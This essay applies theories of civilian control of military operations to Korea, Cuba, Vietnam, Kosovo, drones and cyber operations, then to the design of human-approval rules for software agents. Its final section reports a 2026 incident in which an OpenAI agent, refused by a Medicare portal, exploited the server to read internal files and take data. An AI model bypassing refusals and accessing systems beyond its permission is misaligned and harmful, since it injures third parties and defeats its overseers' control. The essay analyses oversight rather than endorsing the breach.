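These theories differ on when civilians should control a possible pursuit across a neutral border. Under Huntington's division, widening the war is a political decision and chasing an enemy aircraft is a military one, so a pursuit across the border is both. Civilians could settle this beforehand by putting the border in the *rules of engagement*, which state when and where troops may use force. The squadron would then keep its autonomy on its own side of the border. Cohen's leader would probably go further and ask how pilots will recognise the border and what they will do if the enemy fires from the other side. Lamb's leader would intervene if the government knew something about the neutral country that the squadron didn't.

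Feaver's inequality has no separate term for escalation, but a risk of escalation could raise *B*, the value of obedience to civilians, and so justify more burdensome monitoring. It could also widen the gap between civilians' and officers' preferences, because the theory assumes that officers generally favour offensive operations and overwhelming force. The model would then predict that civilians monitor more closely when a conflict might spread. The same reasoning applies to anything else civilians care strongly about, such as the defence budget, so the model doesn't imply that close control is worthwhile *mainly* where escalation is possible.

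Close civilian control doesn't always restrain a conflict. Powell publicly opposed American intervention in Bosnia in 1992, when some civilians favoured it. If civilians are keener than their officers to use force, closer control could increase the risk of escalation.

These theories also make different kinds of claim. Donnithorne presents Feaver's model as an account of what civilians and officers do, rather than what they should do. Feaver's view of what people should do mainly concerns officers' duty. According to *Agency Theory*, he holds that civilians in a democracy have "the right to be wrong" and that the republic does better with "foolish working" than with "enlightened shirking". This argument is about who has the authority to decide. It implies that officers must carry out a bad order faithfully, but not that civilians should supervise more closely when a war might spread, or that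 closer supervision would produce better results.

Cohen and Lamb do say what leaders should do. Cohen's reason for close involvement is that military details affect political aims, and Lamb's is that a superior can sometimes see a danger to the whole mission. Both arguments clearly apply to escalation, but neither is limited to it. The hypothesis that close control is useful mainly where an action could widen a conflict is therefore an inference from these theories and from historical cases. Feaver, Huntington, Cohen and Lamb do not propose it as a rule.

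Even if civilians always supervised more closely when escalation was possible, that wouldn't show they should. A president might do it to avoid blame, or because new monitoring technology had made it easy. Coletta and Feaver examined this technology in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* (2006). Leaders may also look most closely at operations that are already going badly. Close control would then often accompany failure even if it had prevented something worse, much as patients in intensive care die more often than patients on an ordinary ward. A fair test would compare similar crises in which leaders exercised different degrees of control. Because officers can obey an order perfectly and still cause a disaster, the test would judge results by whether the conflict spread and how much harm it did.

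## Where did close civilian control of operations pay, and where did it not?

The historical record shows which decisions civilians kept, what they knew at the time and what happened afterwards, but it can't cleanly test the hypothesis. In several cases leaders later relaxed their control, which allows a rough comparison of before and after.

### The bridges over the Yalu, 1950

In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces under MacArthur were advancing through North Korea towards the Yalu River, which forms most of the border with China. Chinese troops were crossing the river to fight them. On 5 November MacArthur ordered his air force to destroy the Korean ends of the bridges, and he reported the order to Washington the next day in a routine teleconference. The raid might have started before President Truman heard about it. But MacArthur's air commander, General George Stratemeyer, had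 also sent word to Air Force officials, and his message arrived about three and a half hours before the bombers were due to take off.

A chapter of the US Army's official history, available as Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, follows the message up to the president. Robert Lovett, the deputy secretary of defense, doubted that cutting the bridges was worth the risk of bombs landing in China. Dean Rusk, a senior State Department official, knew that the United States had promised to consult Britain before taking action that might involve attacks on Manchuria, the Chinese region across the river. American diplomats were also seeking a Security Council resolution calling on China to stop, and China had a mutual-assistance treaty with the Soviet Union. Bomber crews had no reason to consider these complications. Truman said he would approve the raid only if MacArthur's forces faced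 an immediate and serious threat. An hour and twenty minutes before take-off, the Joint Chiefs sent the order to postpone it.

MacArthur protested that Chinese troops were pouring across the bridges and that they threatened to destroy his command. Two days earlier, he had advised Washington against hasty conclusions. Truman still worried about hitting Manchuria by mistake, but gave way because MacArthur was on the scene and felt so strongly. Truman based his decision on whether the army was in danger, and he relied mainly on MacArthur, who was asking for permission, to judge that danger.

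In the telegram approving the bombing (Office of the Historian, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Commander in Chief, Far East*), the Joint Chiefs allowed MacArthur to bomb the Korean ends of the bridges, but no dams or power plants, and told him to take extreme care to stay out of Chinese airspace. They warned that China and the Soviet Union might treat the bombing as an attack on Manchuria, which could "enlarge the area of conflict".

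The review delayed the raids by two days, to 8 November. The ban on entering Chinese airspace, which was also in MacArthur's original order, was a bigger problem for the crews. General Emmett O'Donnell, who commanded the bombers, later testified that they could reach the main bridges by only one course without crossing the border. Gunners on the Chinese side lined up their batteries along that course, and enemy fighters attacked from Chinese airspace and returned there. By the end of the month the bombers had cut four of the international bridges and damaged most of the others, but the river had frozen in many places and Chinese troops could cross without bridges.

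It's hard to say what the restrictions prevented. China was already in the war, and by late November MacArthur's armies appeared to face about 300,000 Chinese troops, according to a later chapter on Korean War Online. But the ground fighting stayed in Korea, and the Soviet Union never openly joined. American pilots had already hit targets in Manchuria and Siberia by mistake at least three times, and neither China nor the Soviet Union had used those incidents to widen the war. A few stray bombs in November might not have widened it either, although a deliberate campaign against Chinese territory would have been more provocative.

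The larger escalation, China's entry into the war, followed a decision that Washington had approved. China had warned publicly that it would not "stand idly by" as American forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea, but the Truman administration let them cross. The Joint Chiefs still allowed only South Korean ground troops near the Chinese and Soviet borders, a limit that MacArthur dropped on 24 October. Korean War Online's *Signs of Victory*, another chapter of the official history, describes how the Joint Chiefs asked him to explain, received a defiant answer and let his order stand. Chinese divisions had probably begun crossing the Yalu about ten days earlier, so the order can't have caused China to enter the war. Still, Washington had reviewed an air raid within hours but failed to enforce its own rule on a ground advance to the border.

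Civilian control became more selective as the war went on. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the 1952 bombing of North Korean power plants, the commander had been able to order such strikes himself since July 1951, except against the Sui-ho plant on the Yalu. A telegram published by the Office of the Historian shows that in August 1951 the Joint Chiefs still sought the president's approval to bomb Rashin, a port near the Soviet border. Civilians had given up many decisions about bombing but kept those about targets near China and the Soviet Union, which is roughly what they should do if the hypothesis is right.

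MacArthur's supporters thought that sparing Manchuria handicapped American troops. George Marshall, the secretary of defense, testified in a closed hearing in 1951 that the Joint Chiefs had told him the restrictions deprived the troops of some advantage, but that avoiding air attacks on American forces was worth at least as much. The blog ROK Drop quotes this testimony from Smithsonian Magazine. The other side was also holding back. If the Joint Chiefs' judgement was right, the limits helped American troops at least as much as they hurt them, even without counting the risk of a wider war.

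### The quarantine of Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs favoured bombing the sites and invading, but President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine because a blockade is legally an act of war. He feared that a clash at sea would lead to a nuclear exchange, so he controlled details that a captain would normally decide. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *25 years after blink* (1987), he made every boarding decision himself. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Abeyance and Negotiation* records that later in the crisis the Atlantic command still had instructions not to stop or board certain ships heading for Cuba without approval from higher authority.

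Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, supervised the Navy just as closely. *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified records, shows him quizzing an admiral about whose orders the Coast Guard was following in the blockade area. His best-known confrontation was with Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, who had thought the blockade was a mistake. In the version Graham Allison made famous in *Essence of Decision*, McNamara asked exactly what the Navy would do when a Soviet ship reached the line. Anderson held up the Navy's regulations and said the answer was in there. McNamara replied that the aim was to send a political message to Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and forbade anyone to fire without his permission.

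Accounts of the exchange rely heavily on later recollections. *The Secretary and CNO on 23–24 October 1962* (Manthorpe, 2013) describes events in the Navy's intelligence centre that strained relations between McNamara and Anderson, and notes that writers have blamed the relationship for the early end of Anderson's career. This friction was a real drawback of close control, but McNamara's question was reasonable because a procedure written for sinking enemy ships could have defeated the purpose of the quarantine.

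Reports of ships' positions also took hours to reach the White House, so Kennedy and his advisers decided "in virtual darkness", according to *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a JFK: The Last Speech web page that quotes the historian Serhii Plokhy. The delay did no obvious damage because they were deciding whether to stop ships that were still far away. It would have mattered more if they had had only minutes to decide.

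### A signal that looked like an attack

Soviet submarines were harder to deal with because the Navy couldn't reach them by radio underwater. On 23 October Kennedy telephoned the Pentagon to forbid depth-charge attacks meant to force a submarine up. After speaking with McNamara, he allowed practice depth charges, which are about the size of hand grenades and unlikely to damage a submarine. The Navy would drop four or five, and the submarine was supposed to surface and identify itself. The notice in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 987 to Moscow, October 24* (1962) called the charges "harmless explosive sound signals".

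Kennedy saw the danger. A National Security Archive chronology quotes him telling his advisers on 24 October that he didn't want the first thing they attacked to be a Russian submarine. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that his brother Robert described those minutes as the president's time of greatest worry.

He and his advisers did not know two things. The submarine commanders later said they never received the notice about the signals, according to a National Security Archive text reposted on the Cold War Veterans Blog (2012). Each of the four submarines heading for Cuba also carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead close in explosive power to the Hiroshima bomb. The captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull, according to another page from the National Security Archive.

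On 27 October American destroyers dropped practice charges around one of these submarines, B-59. It had been underwater for days, its batteries were almost empty, and crew members were fainting from the heat. Accounts of what followed differ. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit on board, said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper while the boat was still submerged and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine group, then calmed him down and they surfaced. Burr and Blanton note that the other submarine commanders didn't believe Savitsky would have given such an order.

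In an interview reported by the National Security Archive (2022), Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said the worst moment came after B-59 had surfaced that night, when American planes and searchlights convinced Savitsky that war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway down from the tower. Arkhipov, still outside, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov avoided the question of a nuclear launch, though he described planes firing more than 300 shells near the boat. If that is accurate, the pilots went well beyond the procedure Washington had approved, because McNamara had forbidden live ammunition against Soviet vessels.

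Central control was at most only part of the danger. Kennedy's intervention replaced full depth charges with practice ones, and a local commander acting alone would have known no more about the torpedoes. But Kennedy's approval didn't make the signal safe, because nobody had confirmed that the submarine's crew understood it, and they took the explosions for an attack.

### What Kennedy controlled on 27 October

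The same day, a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. According to Glaeser's *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025), the commander of Soviet forces on the island had ordered his troops not to fire without his explicit confirmation. He was ill, and when nobody could reach him, his deputies gave the order. Moscow therefore did not control the most provocative act of the crisis, even though an approval rule was in place. Many of Kennedy's advisers assumed that the Soviet leadership had ordered the attack, and some urged him to bomb the missile site.

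Kennedy refused to order the air strike, and of all the decisions he kept for himself, this is probably the one where close control did the most good. A strike would have killed Soviet soldiers while the two governments were approaching a settlement. Under that settlement, the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. Kennedy, unlike a squadron commander, could weigh the strike against those negotiations.

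Other dangerous actions never came to the president for a decision. A second U-2, on a routine flight to collect air samples near the North Pole, strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters that went up to protect it carried nuclear missiles. At the start of the crisis, officials had postponed a rocket launch from Florida because the rocket would head towards the Soviet Union. It went up on 27 October, perhaps the tensest day of the crisis. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) recounts a similar story from the political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, about a long-range missile at a California base that was ready for a scheduled test when the military went on alert. A president can't review a launch that everyone involved considers routine. Sagan argues that large organisations keep producing such hazards because their routines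 interact in ways that no leader has foreseen.

Historians now give less credit to Kennedy's management than early accounts did. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, describes how the story changed from brilliant American leadership to miscalculation, late compromise and good luck. Glaeser adds that civilians had their own reasons to escalate. Kennedy told his brother that Congress would have impeached him if he had done nothing, and Glaeser thinks he would probably have ordered an invasion if Khrushchev had refused to back down.

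### Who can fire a nuclear weapon

The submarine incident illustrates Glaeser's distinction between the authority to fire a nuclear weapon and the physical ability to fire it. Governments often have to give crews the ability long before anyone authorises them to use it, because communications may fail. The limits on the Soviet submarine crews are uncertain. On B-130, a weapons officer reportedly warned the captain that the torpedo could not be armed without permission from headquarters, which is hard to reconcile with the captains' oral instructions.

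A 1946 law gave control of US nuclear weapons to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, rather than the armed forces. In 1948 military leaders asked for custody and Truman refused. According to the diary of James Forrestal, his secretary of defense, he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The fear was that an officer might start a nuclear war without the president's consent. But the arrangement could have delayed the response to a sudden attack, because the military would have had to collect its weapons from another agency first. Truman released some bombs to the Air Force in 1951, during the Korean War, and by the early 1960s most of the arsenal was in military hands.

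Coded locks then restored some of that control. In 1960 members of Congress visited bases in Europe and found allied aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs and very few American guards. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered *permissive action links* installed on nuclear weapons in Europe. These devices prevent a weapon from being armed until someone enters a code. Feaver, who also wrote a history of nuclear custody, describes the difficulty as an "always/never" problem. The weapons should always work when the president orders it and never work otherwise, but measures that make one more certain can make the other less so.

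The military resisted locks because it wanted nuclear weapons to always work when ordered. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force kept the codes for some of its long-range missiles set to all zeros until the 1970s so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. Until the 1990s, the Navy's missile submarines relied on crew procedures and needed no outside code to launch.

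No American nuclear weapon has ever exploded without authority. That record includes the years before the weapons had code locks, so it doesn't show how much the locks helped. The case for them is still strong, because an unauthorised launch could cause enormous harm and the locks don't require civilians to approve routine work such as bomber patrols. But they can't stop a foolish order from the president, because a lock checks only that the code is right.

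### Choosing targets in Vietnam

The United States bombed North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. President Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers chose many of the targets at Tuesday lunches in the White House. They banned bombing in a belt along the Chinese border and restricted it around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong, mainly because they feared China would intervene as it had in Korea. In 1965 China had warned through British diplomats that it would fight if the United States attacked it.

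Commanders thought the restrictions crippled the bombing campaign against North Vietnam. In the spring of 1965, Washington kept pilots from attacking anti-aircraft missile sites under construction, partly because Soviet advisers might be there. In July a missile from one of the new sites shot down an American jet. Military leaders argued that approving targets gradually gave North Vietnam time to build defences and disperse its supplies, and a Senate subcommittee agreed in 1967.

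Over several years China sent North Vietnam more than 300,000 engineers, anti-aircraft gunners and other support troops, but it did not send combat divisions as it had in Korea. Johnson's restrictions may have helped keep those divisions out. But China was also in political turmoil, on bad terms with the Soviet Union and reluctant to fight the United States again, so it might have held them back even if he had allowed heavier bombing.

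President Richard Nixon's looser control of the war in 1972 allows a partial comparison. He gave commanders more freedom and mined Haiphong harbour, and China still didn't enter the war. But he had visited Beijing that February, so the risk of China entering had already fallen. The 1972 bombing also worked better against North Vietnam's army, which was by then fighting a conventional offensive that needed large amounts of fuel and ammunition.

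The historian Mark Clodfelter argues in *The Limits of Air Power* that the way the communist forces fought mattered more than the restrictions on bombing. In the 1960s the communist forces in the South were fighting mostly as guerrillas and needed few supplies from the North, so even unrestricted bombing would have been unlikely to stop them. This weakens the claim that Johnson's control lost a campaign his generals could have won. His control still put aircrews at risk, because they flew against defences that Washington had declined to hit earlier. Lamb argues that writers have exaggerated both the extent and the harm of civilian micromanagement, especially since Vietnam.

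In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises*, Richard Betts found that once a war had begun, military advisers usually wanted to use more force than civilians did, and to use it sooner. They were not consistently keener than civilians to start using force. Civilian control of targets during a war therefore restrains officers when the two sides are most likely to disagree.

### The embassy in Belgrade

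In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its troops out of Kosovo. The American, British and French governments reviewed sensitive targets. They worried mainly about civilian deaths, which could have split the alliance, and about the reaction of Russia, which opposed the war. General Michael Short, who commanded the air campaign, complained that allied vetoes kept him from hitting the leadership in Belgrade hard on the first night. The alliance stayed together and Yugoslavia withdrew its forces, but it is hard to say how much the vetoes contributed to either result.

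On 7 May an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. In July George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that his agency had proposed the target and located it by an unsuitable method. The databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer's doubts about the target didn't stop the raid.

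The review considered whether an arms agency was a suitable target, but the mistake was about the building's location. A call to someone who had visited the embassy would have helped more than adding reviewers who relied on the same databases. Protesters attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and Beijing suspended military contacts with the United States. Washington called the bombing an accident, paid compensation to the victims' families and the Chinese government, and dismissed one CIA officer. China never fully accepted the explanation, but the dispute remained diplomatic.

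### Drone strikes and raids

Outside recognised war zones, a single strike is less likely to start a war between states, but it can still kill civilians or lead the country where it happens to stop helping the United States. President Obama's guidance of May 2013 required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. Officials from several departments reviewed each person an agency wanted to target. The president made the decision when they disagreed or when the person was American.

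CSIS's *“Micromanagement” and Military Operational Autonomy*, a 2017 commentary by former Pentagon official Alice Hunt Friend, argues that a White House directing tactics from 3,000 miles away is usually too slow and seldom expert enough. But the White House is better placed than a raiding party to foresee reactions like the Yemeni government's temporary ban on further US operations after an American raid in Yemen in January 2017. Friend recommends that the president's staff ask about aims, likely casualties and costs but not approve the movement of individual units, except in some secret operations that may need closer review.

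Near certainty still depended on the information the reviewers had. In January 2015 a strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House said it had no reason to believe hostages were there. Commanders with authority to act on their own made the same kind of error in August 2021, when they ordered a drone strike in Kabul after analysts mistook an aid worker's car for a bomb threat. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

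In 2017, President Trump replaced the 2013 rules with ones that dropped high-level review of each target and allowed strikes on militants who posed no imminent threat to Americans. American strikes in Somalia rose from 35 in 2017 to 63 in 2019, by the military's count. The increase can't be attributed entirely to the new rules, because Trump had separately exempted parts of Somalia from the 2013 limits in March 2017. It is also unclear from these counts whether the extra strikes made anyone safer. The military and outside monitors give widely different estimates of civilian deaths.

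President Biden brought back central approval, temporarily in 2021 and then through a new policy in 2022. CBS News reported in February 2025 that Trump had loosened the limits again. None of these changes led to a war with another state, which suggests that preventing escalation was never the main reason to review these strikes. Protecting bystanders and keeping the cooperation of host governments were better reasons.

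### Cyber operations

Obama's directive of October 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked the following year, required the president's specific approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage or harm to foreign relations. Officials feared that an attack on a foreign network might spread to other computers, reveal valuable access or provoke retaliation. The process slowed operations, because agencies could hold one up until their objections were settled.

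In August 2018 Trump signed a classified memorandum that allowed the defence secretary to approve many operations without the full review. On the day of the midterm elections that November, US Cyber Command cut off internet access at a Russian company that had spread political propaganda. Its commander, General Paul Nakasone, later told Congress that the command had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election. Press reports in 2022 suggested that Biden had reviewed the arrangement and kept most of the delegated authority in place.

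Nobody has publicly traced a wider conflict to this change, but both the operations and any foreign response may be secret, so outsiders have little evidence. The lack of visible escalation could also mean that the risk was small to begin with. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off air strikes and reportedly approved a cyberattack himself, even though it was the less provocative option.

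### What the cases have in common

| Case | Decision kept, and by whom | Escalation feared | Cost of control | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yalu, 1950 | Bombing near the border; Truman | War with China on its own territory, or with the Soviet Union | Two days' delay and more dangerous bombing runs | Fighting stayed in Korea, but China intervened in force |
| Cuba, 1962 | Boarding ships, signalling to submarines and retaliation; Kennedy and McNamara | Nuclear war | Friction with the Navy and decisions based on old reports | A settlement, after a near disaster with B-59 |
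| Nuclear custody | Release of the weapons; the president | A launch nobody authorised | Possible delay under attack | No unauthorised explosion, before or after the locks |
| Vietnam, 1965–68 | Targets in the North; Johnson | Chinese or Soviet intervention | Stronger enemy defences and lost aircraft | China sent support troops only; the bombing failed |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Sensitive targets; allied governments | A split in NATO and a clash with Russia | Delayed or vetoed targets | NATO held together, but a vetted target was an embassy |
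| Drone strikes, from 2013 | Each person targeted; senior officials, sometimes the president | Mostly diplomatic damage | Slower strikes and missed chances | Fatal errors under both central and delegated control |
| Cyber, from 2012 | Operations with serious effects; the president | Retaliation and damage to other networks | Long reviews | More operations after 2018, with no known wider conflict |

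These cases give the hypothesis some support. Close control looks most worthwhile in Cuba and in the custody of nuclear weapons, where one act could have led to a nuclear war. In Korea its drawbacks were small compared with the war Truman feared, and by 1951 civilians were concentrating on the targets nearest China and the Soviet Union. Reviewing each drone strike or cyber operation was less closely linked to escalation, though protecting bystanders could still justify it.

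The pattern may reflect when leaders chose to intervene more than what their control achieved. Truman and Kennedy intervened because the danger was already high. When the danger fell, leaders tended to relax control, as Nixon did in 1972 after his opening to China. Comparing periods of tight and loose control therefore mixes the effect of the control with that of the danger.

Much of the benefit would also consist of wars that never happened. Bouchard (1988), in *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, studied how local commanders can drift away from their leaders' strategy, for example because orders are unclear or events move too fast. Two of the four crises he examined were Arab-Israeli wars, but none led to war between the United States and its opponent. He could look for conditions that might have limited escalation, but he couldn't establish which ones did without a crisis that had led to such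 a war for comparison. Similarly, Johnson's border restrictions may have kept China out of the Vietnam War, or China may never have intended to enter it.

The value of approval depended largely on what the approver knew. Truman and Kennedy contributed something when the important facts were political, such as a promise to Britain or the state of negotiations with Khrushchev. They met Lamb's test in those cases because they could see a danger that officers lower down could not. Approval gave little protection when the important fact was a nuclear torpedo that American intelligence had missed, an embassy's new address or hostages hidden in a compound. The submarine case could have escalated far more seriously than the hostage case, but in both the approver had no way to see the mistake.

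## Is an irreversible action the same as an escalatory one?

An action is escalatory if another party is likely to notice it, object to it and respond in a way that widens or intensifies a conflict, whether or not the action is reversible. A rule requiring human approval only for irreversible actions would not have covered the practice depth charges that a Soviet submarine's crew mistook for an attack in 1962, because the charges were too small to do lasting damage.

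Most software agents aren't involved in an armed conflict that they could escalate. The closest equivalent is a dispute, in which an outsider responds by complaining, suing, cutting off access or passing a new law. In this table, "provoke" covers both military responses and responses like these.

| | Unlikely to provoke anyone | Likely to provoke a response |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Military: move a reserve battalion between two barracks at home. Software: edit a draft under version control. | Military: raise the alert level of nuclear bombers. Software: probe a supplier's server for weaknesses. |
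| **Irreversible** | Military: burn the only copy of an old training archive. Software: delete the company's only copy of old-checkout. | Military: shoot down a neighbour's aircraft. Software: wipe the files on another company's server. |

An action can be escalatory without being irreversible, or irreversible without being escalatory. Bomber crews put on alert can stand down the next morning, and the probe doesn't change the supplier's server, but either action could start a dispute. Deleting the old-checkout branch is permanent but unlikely to start one, because nobody outside the company knows the branch exists.

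If the alert counted as irreversible because the other side can't forget having seen it, which is how Waghmare and Sufi reason about disclosures, so would almost everything an outsider notices. The label would then no longer help anyone choose a safeguard. A backup protects against a mistaken deletion but not against alarming a neighbour, which advance notice can help prevent. A 1986 agreement reached in Stockholm required European states, the United States and Canada to announce large military exercises at least 42 days ahead.

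Even a deliberate signal may not produce the expected response. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide to discourage the Soviet Union from sending troops to Egypt. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the leadership's meetings, later recalled that the alert puzzled the leaders, who decided not to respond. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. NATO meant no threat, but Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. An American intelligence review in 1990 took the danger seriously, though historians still disagree about how great it was.

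A command's wording alone doesn't show whether it is escalatory. An agent might use the same kind of web request to fetch public statistics and to open a file that the site's owner meant to keep private. The owner's reaction could also depend on who sent the request, what else has happened recently and whether the two sides already distrust each other.

### Thresholds, misread moves and chance

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between nuclear powers, explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why a small act can have a large effect. Limits in war tend to settle on lines that both sides can recognise without discussing them, such as a river, a border, or the distinction between nuclear and other weapons. An aircraft that flies one kilometre past a border may do no more damage than one that turns back just before it. But crossing the line changes what the other government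 expects next, because the old limit no longer seems to hold.

Software has boundaries of this kind too, such as login pages and refusal messages, and most people understand them. An agent can read a thousand public pages on a site without anyone minding, but if it bypasses a refusal message to read one more, the site's owner has reason to wonder what other boundaries it will ignore.

In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen described a different route to escalation, in which one side misreads the other's conventional operations. During a conventional war, NATO might have destroyed radars in Eastern Europe to protect its own bombers. Those radars could also have been part of the Soviet Union's warning system against nuclear attack, so Soviet leaders might have concluded that one was coming. An American campaign against submarines in northern waters could likewise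 have threatened those that carried Soviet nuclear missiles. Posen thought the danger was greater because armed forces tend to prefer offensive operations and because the confusion of war makes it hard to tell what the other side intends. He was reasoning from plans and weapons for a war that never took place, so he could explain how it might have escalated but not how likely that was.

Both sides may also understand each other and still lose control. Schelling compared a crisis to two people in a small boat, one of whom rocks it to frighten the other into rowing. The person rocking the boat doesn't have to intend to capsize it, because the threat works by creating a risk that neither of them fully controls. They can correct each movement, but the boat may tip over before they correct the last one. A rule that allows every reversible step would not prevent this.

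### When a way back makes things worse

Schelling also argued that giving up the option to retreat can prevent a conflict. American troops in West Berlin during the Cold War were far too few to stop a Soviet attack, but an attack would have killed many of them and made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. Troops who could have left quietly at the first sign of trouble would have been a weaker deterrent, because the Soviet Union might have tested whether they would leave.

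Irreversible deletion can work in a similar way. A company that permanently erases customers' records after 30 days has less for thieves to steal and can't hand over old records to anyone who demands them. A recoverable archive would protect the company better against its own mistakes but leave it more exposed to theft and outside demands.

An irreversible commitment deters the other side only if they learn of it in time and have an acceptable alternative. If two governments both make it impossible to back down, neither commitment prevents a conflict. Irreversibility can therefore raise or lower the risk of escalation, depending on what the other side knows and when they learn it.

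### Adding the response to the expected loss

The earlier rule for asking multiplied the loss from a wrong action by the chance of error, *p*, but left out what outsiders might do. If *q* is the chance that an outsider responds to the action and *E* is the cost of that response to the principal, the expected loss without approval becomes

*p*[(1−*r*)*L* + *R*] + *q*·*E*

The new term isn't multiplied by *p*, because an outsider may object even when the agent does exactly what its user wanted. *L* and *R* should now exclude the harm from the outsider's response, so that it isn't counted twice.

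The next table compares two actions by a hypothetical agent that is collecting figures on health spending. In the first column, the agent opens a public page. In the second, it opens a file on the same server that the owner never meant to publish. Neither action changes anything, and reading the wrong document wastes a dollar's worth of time. All the numbers are invented.

| | Public page | Private file |
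|---|---|---|
| Chance of reading the wrong document, *p* | 1% | 1% |
| Cost of reading the wrong document | $1 | $1 |
| Chance that the owner responds, *q* | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cost of the response, *E* | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected loss without *q*·*E* | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Expected loss with *q*·*E* | 3 cents | About $2,000 |
| Saved by asking, at a catch rate of 17% | Half a cent | About $340 |

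If a request takes 20 cents' worth of attention and the approver never refuses a good action, asking about the private file is clearly worthwhile, but asking about the public page isn't. Without the new term, the rule would treat the two actions alike. The company doesn't need a precise estimate of *q*, because asking about the private file is worthwhile whenever *q* is above roughly one in 1.7 million.

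The calculation assumes that an approver is as good at noticing a provocation as a mistake. An approver who sees only a web address may not know that the file is private, so the catch rate could be close to zero. Even at 17%, approval would leave an expected loss of about $1,660, so the company should forbid the action unless the file is worth more than that. Asking the owner for the figures would be better still, because an owner who has agreed to share them has little reason to object.

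Adding up *q*·*E* over many actions is harder, because the chance of a response to one action can depend on what the agent did earlier, and perhaps on what other agents from the same company did. For example, a site's owner might ignore nine odd requests and call the police after the tenth.

### An OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal

A real agent crossed this kind of line in June 2026, when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to the portal, which Services Australia runs, between about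 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States).

The server refused some of the agent's requests. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent then chose to "scale the fence", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It used this to read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, list files, and create a small test file and read it back.

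That test file means the agent did slightly more than read, though anyone with access to the server could have deleted it. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, taken passwords, deleted data or kept a way back in. The agent did take aggregate health statistics and internal file names. A gate that applied only to actions causing lasting damage to the server would probably not have stopped it.

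OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email.

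Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern" and complained that the company had taken far too long to report the breach. Marles, however, called the impact relatively minor. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) noted that Australia was already in dispute with large American technology companies over its social media rules. That dispute may have made the government more ready to react.

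The response has continued since then:

- On 24 September the government began a rapid review of its own arrangements and of AI companies' duties to report incidents.
- By 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised to members of parliament and described new safeguards, as reported by White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.
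- On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported plans for a regulator that could fine companies and enforce standards for the most advanced models.
- On 23 November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. It expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

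Some of these measures are not yet settled. The recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting of such incidents, although CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* said companies would have to report them immediately. The review's findings remain unpublished. The government is also weighing a criminal offence of failing to prevent such conduct. ABC News reported that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, while HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says it broke none. Federal police hadn't opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

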